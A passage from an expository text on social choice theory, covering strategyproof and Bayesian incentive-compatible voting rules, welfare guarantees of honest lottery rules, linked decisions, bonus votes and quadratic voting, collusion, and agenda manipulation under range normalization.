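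Their versions of the last two conditions, efficiency and strategyproofness, are deliberately weak. A lottery counts as inefficient only if, for all utility functions that fit the rankings, another lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody. A lie counts as manipulation only if it would help for every utility function that fits the liar's ranking. Each main condition is still necessary for the theorem, apart from neutrality, whose role remains unclear. Random serial dictatorship fails only efficiency, serial dictatorship in a fixed order fails only anonymity, and a rule called maximal lotteries fails only strategyproofness.

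Brandl and colleagues used a computer to find the proof. They encoded the case of four people and four options as logical conditions and inequalities, and ran a solver that checks whether these can all hold at once. The solver found a contradiction involving 47 sets of rankings and 94 nontrivial constraints. They translated this into a formal proof, which a second program verified. Larger cases follow because a rule for more people or options would also yield one for four of each. The extra people could be indifferent to everything, and the extra options could be ones that the original four people all like least.

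The theorem also covers rules that use utilities, because fixing one utility function for each ranking turns such a rule into a rule for rankings. In Brandt's statement of the result, the impossibility holds even if each ranking, including those with ties, has only one possible utility function. So even if people's rankings revealed exactly how strongly they feel, no efficient, anonymous and neutral rule would be strategyproof.

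### Which premises relative utilitarianism meets

Relative utilitarianism satisfies unanimity, because an option that is everyone's only favorite gets a full point from each person and every other option gets less. The rule also accepts any utility function, but it isn't a random dictatorship, since it can choose a compromise that is nobody's favorite. With three or more options, Hylland's theorem therefore implies that some people will sometimes gain by lying, whether the rule breaks ties in a fixed order or by lot.

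Variance and sum normalization also choose an option that is everyone's only favorite, so they fail for the same reason. This supports the claim about lying in the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, but the theorem does not cover the post's other claim, about irrelevant options.

Many more rules are strategyproof without unanimity. *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, by van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà, describes a large class of them. However, Dutta and colleagues report that the same paper shows that any strategyproof rule is unilateral if its probabilities change smoothly enough with the reported utilities. Without unanimity, a council might also reject an option that every member likes best, which would be hard to defend to them.

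Restricting people's utilities can help more. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) studies rules that need to be strategyproof only for people with certain utility functions. One such rule chooses an option for certain if all but k people rank it first, and otherwise chooses a random person's favorite. If utilities run from 0 to 1, honesty is always best for people who value their second choice at no more than 1/(k + 1).

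Ann values B at 0.7, which is above the limit even when k is 1. Suppose eight of ten people rank B first, one ranks C first and Ann ranks A first. An honest vote gives her an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.66, but voting for B guarantees that B wins and gives her 0.7. Lederer also proves that if people may be nearly indifferent between their top two options, no strategyproof rule can be much more decisive than an equal-weight random dictatorship if it never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other option. A council would need to be confident that its members have strong favorites, and it can't check this by asking them.

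The remaining premise is that honesty must be a dominant strategy. Relative utilitarianism violates it, as Ana's false report about the market showed. The proof uses the full strength of this premise, which requires honesty to be best for Ann even when Bob is almost indifferent between two options, however unlikely that is. People who only want to do well on average, given what they expect from others, may have less reason to lie, as they did under variance normalization with equal tie chances.

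## What weaker demands for honesty allow

Strategyproofness requires honesty to be Ann's best policy whatever Bob reports. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that it be best on average, given her beliefs about Bob and assuming that he is honest too. Let P_x(v) be the average chance that option x wins if a person reports v, where the average runs over that person's beliefs about everyone else. The rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if

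the sum over x of u(x) P_x(u) ≥ the sum over x of u(x) P_x(v)

for every person, every true utility function u and every other report v.

### Honest on average

This weaker condition allows rules that are not random dictatorships, even if they satisfy unanimity. Dutta and colleagues' compromise rule for Ann and Bob could give the third option only a small probability. Suppose we make the compromise certain:

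1. If they have the same favorite, choose it.
2. If they have different favorites and both value the third option at 0.5 or more, choose the third option.
3. Otherwise, toss a coin between the two favorites.

Ann thinks that Bob is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, and that there is a 50 percent chance he values his second choice at 0.5 or more. Her report then gives her these chances:

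| Ann's report for her second choice | First choice wins | Second choice wins | Last choice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 or more | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Moving from the first row to the second lowers her chance of getting her first choice by 1/24 and raises her chance of getting her second by 1/12. This is worthwhile exactly when she values her second choice at 0.5 or more. She can't gain by misreporting her ranking either, because neither row gives a lower-ranked option a better chance than a higher-ranked one.

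Her honesty depends on her knowing little about Bob. Suppose she values C at 1, A at 0.9 and B at 0, and learns that Bob ranks B first and values C at more than 0.5. An honest report leads to a coin toss between B and C, which is worth 0.5 to her. If she instead claims that A is her favorite and C a close second, C becomes the compromise and wins for certain.

### Scale and intensity

How much of the information in people's utilities can an honest rule use? Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, study this for utilities that nobody has normalized, so that a report of (2, 1, 0) differs from one of (1, 0.5, 0). They define two ways in which a rule can ignore information:

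- A vNM-ordinal rule (named after von Neumann and Morgenstern) gives the same lottery for any two reports that differ only in their zero and unit. It ignores scale but may respond to how strongly someone prefers one option to another.
- A strongly ordinal rule gives the same lottery for any two reports with the same ranking, so it ignores intensity as well.

Two kinds of continuity apply only to changes in a report that leave the ranking unchanged. Under cone continuity, a small enough change in someone's report changes the lottery only slightly, but how small it must be may vary from one report to another. Under uniform cone continuity, the same threshold must work for all reports, including those where every utility is close to zero.

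Cone continuity forces an honest rule to be vNM-ordinal, and uniform cone continuity forces it to be strongly ordinal. Both results hold for strategyproof voting rules and for Bayesian incentive compatible rules, but in the Bayesian case they apply to a person's average chances rather than to the lottery for each set of reports.

Without continuity, scale can matter. In one of Ehlers and colleagues' examples, a single person ranks A above B above C, and the rule chooses between two lotteries:

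| Lottery | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| M | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The rule selects L if the person's utility gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, and M if it is smaller. If the gaps are equal, it selects M when A's utility exceeds C's by more than 1, and L otherwise. The expected utility of L minus that of M is

¼ [(u_A − u_B) − (u_B − u_C)],

so an honest person always gets the lottery they prefer. When the gaps are equal, the two lotteries are worth the same and there is no reason to lie. But (2, 1, 0) leads to M and (1, 0.5, 0) leads to L, although the two reports describe the same preferences.

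Scale matters here only because it breaks an exact tie, and Ehlers and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Doubling all of someone's utilities doesn't change which available lottery is best for them, so in an honest rule scale can affect the choice only when several lotteries are tied for best. The utility functions that produce such ties form a set with zero volume, and cone continuity removes even these exceptions.

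Uniform cone continuity goes further because raw utilities can be arbitrarily small. Suppose a rule gives different lotteries for (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0). If the rule is vNM-ordinal, dividing both reports by a million leaves each lottery unchanged. But the reports are then almost identical, so uniform continuity requires the lotteries to be almost identical too. We can shrink the reports as much as we like without changing the lotteries, so the two lotteries must be the same.

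This argument doesn't work for normalized reports, which can't shrink toward zero. In *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, Heo and Manjunath (2025) therefore use a milder condition that requires ordinary continuity among normalized utilities with the same ranking. They find that when three people each receive one of three objects, the lotteries still don't depend on intensity if the rule is efficient and strategyproof and nobody can change another person's lottery without changing their own. It is unknown whether this holds for more than three people.

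### Adding up utilities

Ehlers and colleagues apply their continuity theorem to rules that maximize a weighted sum of raw utilities. They prove that none of these rules is Bayesian incentive compatible, except a dictatorship that gives one person all the weight. They assume that:

- utilities lie between zero and a common upper limit
- people can have any ranking without ties
- each person's beliefs about the others don't depend on their own utilities
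- these beliefs have a density that is positive everywhere, so they rule out no region of the others' possible utilities.

Suppose someone values their favorite at half the upper limit and everything else at almost nothing. Doubling their report makes their favorite win more often, so their average chances depend on the report's scale. Those chances also change continuously with the report, because the others' utilities are spread out. By the theorem, an honest rule cannot have both properties, so this rule is not honest.

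This theorem doesn't cover relative utilitarianism, because range normalization cancels any doubling. But relative utilitarianism can still fail the Bayesian test. Suppose Ann and Bob use it with three options and break ties by lot. Ann again thinks that all six rankings are equally likely for Bob, and that his utility for his second choice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If her utility for her own second choice is 0.7, reporting it honestly gives her an expected utility of 0.855, while reporting 0 gives her 0.892. Her best report is 0 if her true utility is below 0.8 and 1 if it is above 0.8, so she exaggerates much as she would in a large election.

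Other rules can use normalized intensities without this problem. Ehlers and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Kim showing that, for any rule based only on rankings, some Bayesian incentive compatible rule using range-normalized utilities produces a higher expected total.

### Protecting only some utility functions

Without relying on beliefs, a rule can be strategyproof for only some kinds of people. For example, Lederer's rule chooses a random person's favorite unless all but k people rank the same option first. Under this rule, honesty is always best for someone if the gap in utility between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last choices.

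The condition comes from the case where B is one vote short. Suppose there are n people, k of them rank C first, Ann ranks A first and everyone else ranks B first. If Ann switches to B, she gives up a 1/n chance of A but also removes a k/n chance of C, her least favorite. With utilities of 1 for A, b for B and 0 for C, she loses (1 − b)/n and gains kb/n, so honesty is best only if 1 − b ≥ kb.

Protecting more decisive outcomes in this way gets harder as k grows. Lederer's other rule, OMNI*, avoids this problem. If a majority ranks an option first, OMNI* chooses it. Otherwise, it draws at random from the options that at least one person ranks first. Honesty is best for people who value their second choice at no more than the average of all their utilities, however many people vote. With three options, b can be at most 0.5. Suppose five people rank B first, five rank C first and Ann ranks A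 first. An honest vote gives her an expected utility of (1 + b)/3. Voting for B gives B a majority and Ann a utility of b, which is larger only if b is above 0.5.

OMNI* becomes more demanding with more options. If someone has five options and values all but their favorite at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the favorite must be worth at least 9 under OMNI*. Under the first rule, it must be worth at least 6 when k is 1 and at least 9 when k is 2.

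With three options, the limit of 0.5 still applies to any rule that depends only on how many people put each option in each position and that always chooses an option all but one person rank first. Rules that use more information from the rankings can do better. A computer search found one for four people that chooses any option with three first-place votes and gives anyone whose b is between 1/3 and 2/3 no reason to lie. A larger group can use it by drawing four members at random.

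Lederer also considers rules that always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. Suppose three people have the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, with utilities of 1, b and 0 for their first, second and third choices. No option beats both others by majority vote, but each person can make their second choice the Condorcet winner by moving it to the top. The lottery must be worth at least b to each of them, or they could gain by doing so. Every option is worth 1 to one person, b to another and 0 to the third, so their expected utilities add up to 1 + b. Therefore 1 + b ≥ 3b, or b ≤ 0.5.

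In some sets of rankings, a voter can also replace a Condorcet winner they rank second with this kind of deadlock. Preventing that requires b ≥ 0.5. A Condorcet rule for three options can therefore ensure honesty only when b = 0.5. Lederer shows that choosing at random whenever there is no Condorcet winner works in that case, because the random draw is worth exactly as much as the second choice.

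With four or more options, the first constraint requires each person's second choice to be no better than halfway between their best and worst options, and the other requires their second-to-last choice to be no worse than halfway. Both can't hold, because the second choice is better than the second-to-last. So no Condorcet rule is honest, even if each ranking comes with only one possible utility function. The proof covers groups of five, seven, or nine or more people.

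The limits are strictest for people who are nearly indifferent between their top two options. Suppose a rule never chooses an option if everyone prefers another. With three options and ten people, it can't always choose an option with nine first-place votes and also give people whose b is 8/9 or more no reason to lie. Ann's 0.7 lies between that limit and the 2/3 that the four-person rule can handle, and Lederer leaves open whether a better rule could work for her. Guaranteeing a popular option just a high chance of winning can also be impossible. If people value their second choice at 0.99, a rule of this kind that gives them no reason to lie can't guarantee an option much more than a 92 percent chance when 90 percent rank it first.

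### How much total utility an honest rule can guarantee

A council that wants everyone to be honest, whatever their utilities and beliefs, could instead give up unanimity. To measure what it could then achieve, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen divide a rule's expected total range-normalized utility by the highest total of any option. The rule's guarantee is the lowest value of this ratio across all sets of utilities.

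With m options, choosing one at random guarantees 1/m of the maximum welfare in expectation. In large groups, choosing a random person's favorite guarantees at most a constant multiple of 1/m, and drawing two options for a majority vote guarantees only about 1/m². Normalization makes it possible to improve on 1/m. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) proves that without normalization, no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 1/m in a large enough group, since one person's enormous utility could outweigh everyone else's.

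Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve on 1/m by combining two lotteries. Their rule picks an option at random three-quarters of the time. Otherwise, it picks a random person and then a random option from that person's top √m. Nobody gains by lying, because moving a worse option into their top group pushes out a better one. The rule guarantees at least 0.37 m^(−3/4).

Lee (2019), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, proposes shrinking the top group to m^(1/3) options and replacing the random option with a random person's favorite, with the rule's two parts equally likely. Lee states a guarantee of order m^(−2/3), but the last step of the proof contains an algebra mistake, and the rule can fall to order m^(−5/6). This happens when a share m^(−1/6) of people like one common option X almost as much as their top m^(1/3) options, everyone else likes only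 a single option, and the two groups spread their favorites evenly over separate halves of the menu. The rule then never chooses X and usually chooses an option that hardly anyone likes.

Putting the random option back restores the better guarantee. Let q be about m^(1/3). Half the time the rule picks a random option, and half the time it picks from the top q options of a random person. Let X be the best option and W its total utility among n people. There are two cases:

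- At least half of W comes from people who don't have X in their top q. Each of them likes at least q other options as much as X, so all the options' totals add up to at least qW/2. A random option then has an expected total of at least qW/(2m), and the rule achieves at least q/(4m) of the best total.
- More than half of W comes from people who do have X in their top q. There must be at least W/2 of them, since nobody contributes more than 1. The rule therefore picks X with a probability of at least W/(4nq). The random option adds at least n/(2mW) of the best total, because everyone gives some option a 1. One of these numbers rises with W and the other falls, and the larger is always at least 1/√(8mq).

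Both bounds are of order m^(−2/3).

In Dutta and colleagues' example, where 1,000 people share a second choice among 1,001 options, random dictatorship achieves about 0.1 percent of the best total. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's rule achieves about 1 percent, and the repaired rule, with q equal to 10, about 5 percent. But if everyone ranked the same option first, the repaired rule would choose it only about 5 percent of the time. Choosing a random person's favorite, a random option, or a random option from a random person's top ten, each a third of the time, would raise this to 37 percent without changing the order of the guarantee.

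### What no honest rule can reach

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that m^(−2/3) is the best possible order for two kinds of strategyproof rule: those that use only rankings, and those that pick one person at random and use only that person's report. Suppose there are again 1,001 options. A thousand people each like only one option, a different one for each person, and rank X last. Another hundred people value X at almost 1, and each of them likes ten options slightly more than X, a different ten for each person. The values people give X add up to nearly 100, and no other option's total is much more than 2.

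A rule that draws one person has a 1 in 11 chance of drawing someone who likes X. That person prefers ten other options to X. If the rule treats all options alike, it can't give X a better chance than any of those ten, because the person would then gain by swapping the two in their report. X therefore wins at most 1 time in 11 when the rule draws such a person. Overall, X has less than a 1 percent chance of winning, and the rule achieves at most about 3 percent of the best total. Drawing two options and holding a vote between them does no better, because X is rarely one of the two.

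Lee concludes that m^(−2/3) is optimal for all strategyproof rules, but this proof doesn't cover rules that combine the scores of several people. For those, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove only that no rule can guarantee 94 percent when there are at least three people and three options. Their proof uses these utilities:

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
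| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

A has the highest total, 2.3, against 2 for B and 1 for C. A rule that achieves at least 94 percent of the highest total must choose A at least 54 percent of the time, so person 1 gets at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 = 0.838. Now suppose person 1 reports almost 0 for A. B then has the highest reported total, and the rule must achieve at least 94 percent of 2, or 1.88. This requires 0.6a + b to be at least about 0.88, where a and b are the new probabilities of choosing A and B. Person 1's true expected utility is 0.7a + b, which is therefore also at least about 0.88. This is more than the 0.838 available from reporting honestly, so person 1 would lie.

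If people may be indifferent between options, the limit is much lower when options vastly outnumber people. With m options, the guarantee then shrinks toward zero at a rate of log log m / log m or faster. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen derive this from the assignment problem by treating every possible assignment of objects as a separate option. For n people and n objects, *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (2014) proves that no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than order 1/√n of the best total. According to *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching* (2014), letting people choose objects in a random order achieves this rate.

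Some of the loss would remain even if everyone were honest. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports that, with honest voters, the best lottery rule that sees only rankings can fall short of the best total utility by a factor of order √m. The comparison is rough because research on distortion usually scales each person's utilities to add up to 1 instead of using range normalization.

### Three options

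Small menus allow much better guarantees. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen calculated these for three options and large groups:

| Strategyproof rule | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| Random option | 0.333 |
| Random favorite | 0.5 |
| Best rule that uses one person's ranking | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Best rule that uses only rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Quadratic lottery | 0.618 |
| Quadratic lottery 71% of the time, random favorite 29% | above 0.660 |

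The quadratic lottery, designed by Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz, draws one person and uses the strength of that person's preferences. If they value their second choice at α, the chances are:

- (4 − α²)/6 for their first choice
- (1 + 2α)/6 for their second
- (1 − α)²/6 for their last.

Someone who reports α′ instead of α loses exactly (α − α′)²/6 in expected utility, so the loss is small for small lies and grows for larger ones. Ann values B at 0.7, so if the rule draws her, A has a 58.5 percent chance, B 40 percent and C 1.5 percent. The mixture in the last row guarantees more than any rule based only on rankings can, so honest rules can do better by using intensity. But no rule that draws a single person can guarantee more than 0.75.

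These guarantees describe the worst case, and most groups will do better. In the town of people like Ann, Bob and Cal, the quadratic lottery gives an expected total of about 51.8 points per hundred people, or 82 percent of the best option's 63. That is slightly more than random dictatorship gives, but less than the 54.1 that relative utilitarianism gives when everyone exaggerates.

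## Making exaggeration costly

The honest rules so far settle each decision separately, and they get honesty by making worse decisions. A council with many decisions ahead can instead ask people how much they care about each issue and make every strong claim use up something they will want for another purpose, such as one of a limited number of strong reports, a spare vote or money.

### Reports on a quota

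Suppose Lea and Max must decide whether to build a bike lane. Each may be for or against it, and getting their way may be worth 2 or 1 to them. All four possibilities are equally likely, and neither knows the other's preferences. If they disagree, the best rule would side with whoever cares more. But if getting her way is worth 1 to Lea and Max is honest, she can raise her chance of getting it from 5/8 to 7/8 by claiming a 2. The claim has no downside for her, so she will always make it, and so will Max. The best they can do is vote, and toss a coin if they disagree.

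Lea and Max now also face an unrelated decision about keeping the pool open later. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, propose settling such issues together. Lea and Max must each mark one issue as a 2 and the other as a 1, and the rule treats these marks as true. Marking an issue as a 2 still raises Lea's chance of winning it by 25 percentage points, but she can do this for only one issue. If the bike lane is worth 2 to her and the pool is worth 1, the higher mark gains her 0.5 on the bike lane but only 0.25 on the pool, so she tells the truth.

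Someone who cares equally about both issues has to misstate one of them, and can pick which one at random. Jackson and Sonnenschein calculate the effect in an extended version of the paper from 2004. On an issue where the two people disagree and care by different amounts, a coin toss picks the wrong side half the time. With linked reports, the chance of an error is:

- 0 if each person cares more about one issue than the other
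- 1/4 if one of them cares equally about both
- 1/2 if both do.

These cases average out to 1/4, half the error rate of separate votes.

With more issues, the rule requires each person's reports to match the expected frequencies. If people feel strongly about half of issues on average, everyone must mark exactly half the issues as strong. Lea will rarely feel strongly about exactly half, so she usually has to misstate her feelings about some. On average, she does this for 25 percent of issues when there are two, about 4 percent when there are 100, and 0.4 percent when there are 10,000.

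The quota is a stricter kind of normalization. Range normalization turns each two-option issue into a majority vote, which loses which issue matters more to Lea. The quota fixes how often she may use each number across all the issues, so she can choose only where to use each one.

It can also restrain the exaggeration that spoils relative utilitarianism. Suppose Ann faces a long series of choices among three options, and her middle option is worth 0.7 half the time and 0 the other half. If she reports 0 when the truth is 0.7, she will have to report 0.7 at some point when the truth is 0.

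### The limit theorem

Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem covers any target rule that is efficient when expected utilities are calculated before people learn their preferences. If everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 on every issue, relative utilitarianism qualifies because it gives the highest expected total utility.

Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the linking rule has equilibria in which the chance of a wrong decision on any given issue goes to zero as the number of linked issues K grows. In these equilibria, as in Bayesian incentive compatibility, honesty is best on average, except where the quota forces a lie. When K is large, someone who lies as little as possible also gets nearly the utility that the target rule would give them, whatever the others do. Every equilibrium must therefore give people nearly that utility.

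The proof depends on the target rule being efficient. Suppose Lea could gain by swapping her true reports between two kinds of issue. Other people would still face the same mix of reports from her, so their expected utility would not change. A rule with the swap built in would then help Lea and hurt nobody, which contradicts the target rule's efficiency.

Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected one detail in their *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*. In the original theorem, people tell as few lies as the quota permits, but they sometimes prefer to tell more. Suppose someone is equally likely to want to swim, hike or read on each of three days, and must report each activity once. They actually want to swim on the first two days and hike on the third. They could meet the quota with one lie by reporting reading for the second day. But if they hate reading on a day when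 they want to swim, they may prefer to report hiking for the second day and reading for the third. The number of lies can be as high as the minimum multiplied by one less than the number of preference types. The share of lies still goes to zero, so the limit result stands.

The assumptions are more of a problem than this correction:

- Each person's preferences on every issue come from the same distribution, independently of their preferences on other issues and of other people's preferences.
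- The designer knows this distribution.
- A person's total utility is the sum of their utilities on the separate issues.
- People's utilities don't depend on information that only others have.

Adding more issues does not fix the errors that a wrong quota causes. If Lea feels strongly about three-quarters of the issues but may mark only half, she will understate about a quarter of all issues, however many there are. According to *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), recent work by Ball and Kattwinkel puts an upper bound on the errors a wrong quota can cause and shows that no other way of linking decisions guarantees fewer. *Prior-Free Delegation* itself studies someone who delegates several decisions to a better-informed agent, and finds that linking them has no benefit when the joint distribution of the circumstances behind them is unknown.

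The issues can come up at different times, with anyone who has used up their strong reports unable to make more. The result still holds if there are enough issues and people care almost as much about later decisions as about earlier ones.

### A spare vote

A council that does not know the distribution could use a cruder budget, such as the storable votes proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella. Committee members can save a vote on one decision and cast it on a later one. Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, report that participants in experiments cast more votes when they cared more, and that total utility was typically higher than under majority voting.

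Their own scheme is for several yes-or-no referenda held on the same day. Each voter gets one vote on each referendum, plus a bonus vote to add to any one of them. Nobody gains by voting against their own side, so the only decision is where to put the bonus vote. If preferences follow the same distribution on every issue, then in the only equilibrium, people put it on the issue they care about most.

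This helps a voter on one issue and hurts on the others, because everyone's bonus votes make the totals vary more and a single vote is then less likely to matter. Suppose there are three referenda in a large electorate, and people's intensities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each voter has 41 percent more influence than under majority voting on the issue with the bonus vote, and 29 percent less on the other two. On average, the three issues are worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 to the voter, so the gain is

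(1.41 × 0.75 + 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.25) / 1.5 ≈ 1.06.

The scheme improves on random decisions by 6 percent more than majority voting does. But if the bonus vote counted as more than four ordinary votes, the scheme would do worse than majority voting.

Casella and Gelman also calculate the gain from graded bonus votes worth 0, 1, 2 and so on, when each person must use exactly one of these votes on each issue. This rule is close to Jackson and Sonnenschein's quota.

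| Number of referenda | Gain from one bonus vote | Gain from graded bonus votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% |
| 50 | 1% | 15% |

Giving people several equal bonus votes may fail to discourage exaggeration if they can cast more than one on the same issue. In one of Casella and Gelman's examples, everyone puts all their bonus votes on a single issue, just as people put all their points on one option under sum normalization.

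The table's percentages overstate the practical benefit when both sides feel equally strongly. In a large electorate, majority voting is then barely better than a coin toss for the average person, so 6 percent of its advantage is very little. The scheme is more useful when the electorate is evenly split but one side cares more. Majority voting still amounts to a coin toss, but under the scheme the side that casts more bonus votes is almost certain to win. The side that cares more on average usually casts more, but it may not if its supporters all care moderately and its opponents are divided between the indifferent and the passionate.

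### Paying the square

Quadratic voting replaces the fixed stock of votes with a price. People choosing between two options can buy any number of votes v, including fractions, and pay v² for them. Let u be the amount of money that getting the preferred option is worth to someone, and p the chance that one more vote changes the result. Buying v votes then brings an expected gain of

puv − v².

An extra vote is worth pu and costs about 2v, so the person stops buying at v = pu/2. If everyone has the same p, their votes are proportional to how much they care, and the option worth more in total wins. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, note that only a quadratic price does this, because only a quadratic function has a linear marginal cost. They credit an early version of the argument to Hylland and Zeckhauser, who also proposed the artificial-money market for assigning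 objects.

Suppose a new bus stop is worth 10 to one person and 20 to another, and a third would pay 40 to prevent it. Let p be 0.1.

| Price of v votes | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| v² | 0.5 + 1 | 2 | No bus stop |
| v³ | 0.58 + 0.82 | 1.15 | Bus stop |

Charging the square of the number of votes gives the right answer, since 40 is more than 30. Charging the cube makes large numbers of votes so expensive that the third person's stronger preference no longer outweighs two weaker ones. A constant price per vote would have the opposite fault, because anyone who found one vote worth buying would want to buy as many as possible.

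People don't all have the same p in equilibrium. Lalley and Weyl assume that many people's values are drawn independently from a known distribution. If the average value favors one option, most people buy very few votes, and the vote total stays modest. Someone with an extreme value on the losing side may then find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance of having such a person in the group shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of people. According to the abstract of *Quadratic Voting*, the expected waste generally shrinks at the same rate.

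### More than two options

With several options, people can buy votes for or against each one and pay the sum of the squared vote counts. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third cost 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. The rule divides each person's payment equally among the other voters.

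*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version in which the votes determine a lottery. Monroe and Waggoner (2024) state in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* that an option with a total of A votes wins with a probability proportional to e^A. Totals of 2, 1 and 0 give chances of about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

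Votes are then no longer proportional to utilities. Let q_x be the chance that option x wins, ū a person's expected utility from the lottery, and c a constant that multiplies the price. Setting the marginal gain equal to the marginal cost gives

votes for x = q_x (u_x − ū) / 2c.

Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.7 and 0. If A and B are the likely winners and C has almost no chance, she buys votes against B, because B is worse than what she expects, and spends almost nothing on C. Her votes then rank B below C, although she likes B much better. The totals can still be informative because q_x is the same for everyone, so the votes for x add up to q_x times the difference between x's total utility and the expected total. But an option that seems unlikely to win attracts few votes even if most people like it, which makes the equilibrium harder to analyze.

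For two options, Monroe and Waggoner prove that a suitable price achieves at least 1 − (2/T)^(2/5) of the best total utility in equilibrium, where T is the best total divided by the largest individual value. If T is 1,000, this is about 92 percent. For m options, without further assumptions, they can guarantee only 1/m of the best total, the same as choosing at random. They report that Eguia and colleagues get much closer to the best total in large groups by assuming that everyone's values come independently from the same distribution.

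### Collusion

When each additional vote costs more than the last, people have a reason to split their purchases with others. One person pays 100 for 10 votes, but ten people who buy one vote each pay only 10 in total.

People who disagree can still save money by coordinating their votes. Georgescu and colleagues give an example in which five people cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, for a net total of 3 votes and a cost of 157. If they cancel opposing votes and cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the total is still 3, but the cost is 5 and nobody pays more than before. People can also save by trading votes between options. If one person casts 5 votes on one option and 1 on another, and a second person does the reverse, each pays 26. If both cast 3 votes on each option, the totals are the same and each pays 18. With a fixed budget, each could spend the remaining 8 on more votes, which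 would increase both totals by about 20 percent.

The main defense against collusion is a secret ballot. If nobody can prove how they voted, each member of a coalition can break the agreement without being caught. Georgescu and colleagues also cite Weyl, who finds that a coalition must be large relative to the population to do much harm. They think this makes collusion unlikely in an election the size of California's but a real danger in a small group.

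Jackson and Sonnenschein's rule has its own check for coordinated reports. If several people coordinate, for example by always marking the same issues as strong, certain combinations of reports will appear more often than independent preferences would produce. The rule replaces these suspicious reports with random ones that meet the quota. As the number of issues grows, the most that any coalition member can gain goes to zero. With only a few issues, honest people's reports can also match by chance, which makes coordination harder to distinguish from coincidence.

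### Who chooses the issues

Tying issues together gives power to whoever decides which ones to include. Suppose two members of a five-person committee want a playground and care about it more than anything else on the agenda, so they spend their bonus votes on it. The other three mildly oppose it but save their bonus votes for a dispute about parking, so the playground wins by 4 votes to 3.

Now the chair adds a proposal to close the street where the two supporters live. The supporters move their bonus votes to this issue and defeat the closure by 4 votes to 3, but without those bonus votes the playground loses by 3 votes to 2. The closure didn't need to pass for the chair to block the playground. A chair can use the same tactic when voters have a fixed stock of strong reports or voting credits.

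Casella and Gelman treat the list of referenda as part of the design, so a council could set rules in advance for how issues get onto a shared ballot. Quadratic voting with money avoids much of the problem, because buying votes on the street closure doesn't directly reduce how many votes someone may buy on the playground.

Even without a scheming chair, the issues may differ in ways that affect how people use their votes. In one of Casella and Gelman's examples, people tend to feel more strongly about one of two referenda. That referendum attracts more bonus votes, so each has less effect, and some people do better to use theirs on the other one, even though they care about it slightly less. The bonus vote can still improve on majority voting if it doesn't count for too much, but Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem no longer applies. If the issues interact, for example because someone wants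 the playground only if the street closes, even adding up utilities issue by issue is wrong. Four yes-or-no issues then have to be treated as a single choice among 16 combinations.

### Money or credits

When people pay with money, the number of votes they buy under quadratic voting depends on how much they are willing to pay. Suppose a park would improve two people's lives equally, but the richer one would pay 400 for it and the poorer one 40. The richer person still buys ten times as many votes, even though quadratic pricing makes them cost a hundred times as much.

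The usual reply is to give everyone the same number of credits, which have no other use. When people vote on several equally close two-option issues, they then divide their votes in proportion to how much they care about each. With 100 credits, someone who cares about only one issue can cast 10 votes on it, while someone who cares equally about four can cast 5 on each. If there is only one decision, though, leftover credits are worthless, so everyone spends them all. Someone who barely cares then has as much influence as someone with a great deal at stake, and the best ballot is the same as under variance normalization.

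Equal credits therefore depend on the same kind of ethical assumption as normalization, that everyone should have equal influence whatever their stakes. Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl, in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, propose instead that each person be allowed to impose the same cost on the rest of society.

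## Adding and removing options when utilities are scaled by range

The committee chair defeated the playground by adding a second issue, which drew away its supporters' bonus votes. Under range normalization, an organizer can do something similar by adding an option to a single decision. Each person's utilities are scaled to the same range across the whole menu, so a new option can shrink the differences between the existing ones.

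Suppose Dina, Eli and Fay must choose between A and B. Dina's utilities are 10 for A and 0 for B, while Eli and Fay each have 6 for A and 10 for B. With two options, each person's favorite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so B wins by 2 to 1. An organizer who prefers A then adds option D, which Dina values at 5 and Eli and Fay value at 0.

| Person | A without D | B without D | A with D | B with D | D |
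|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
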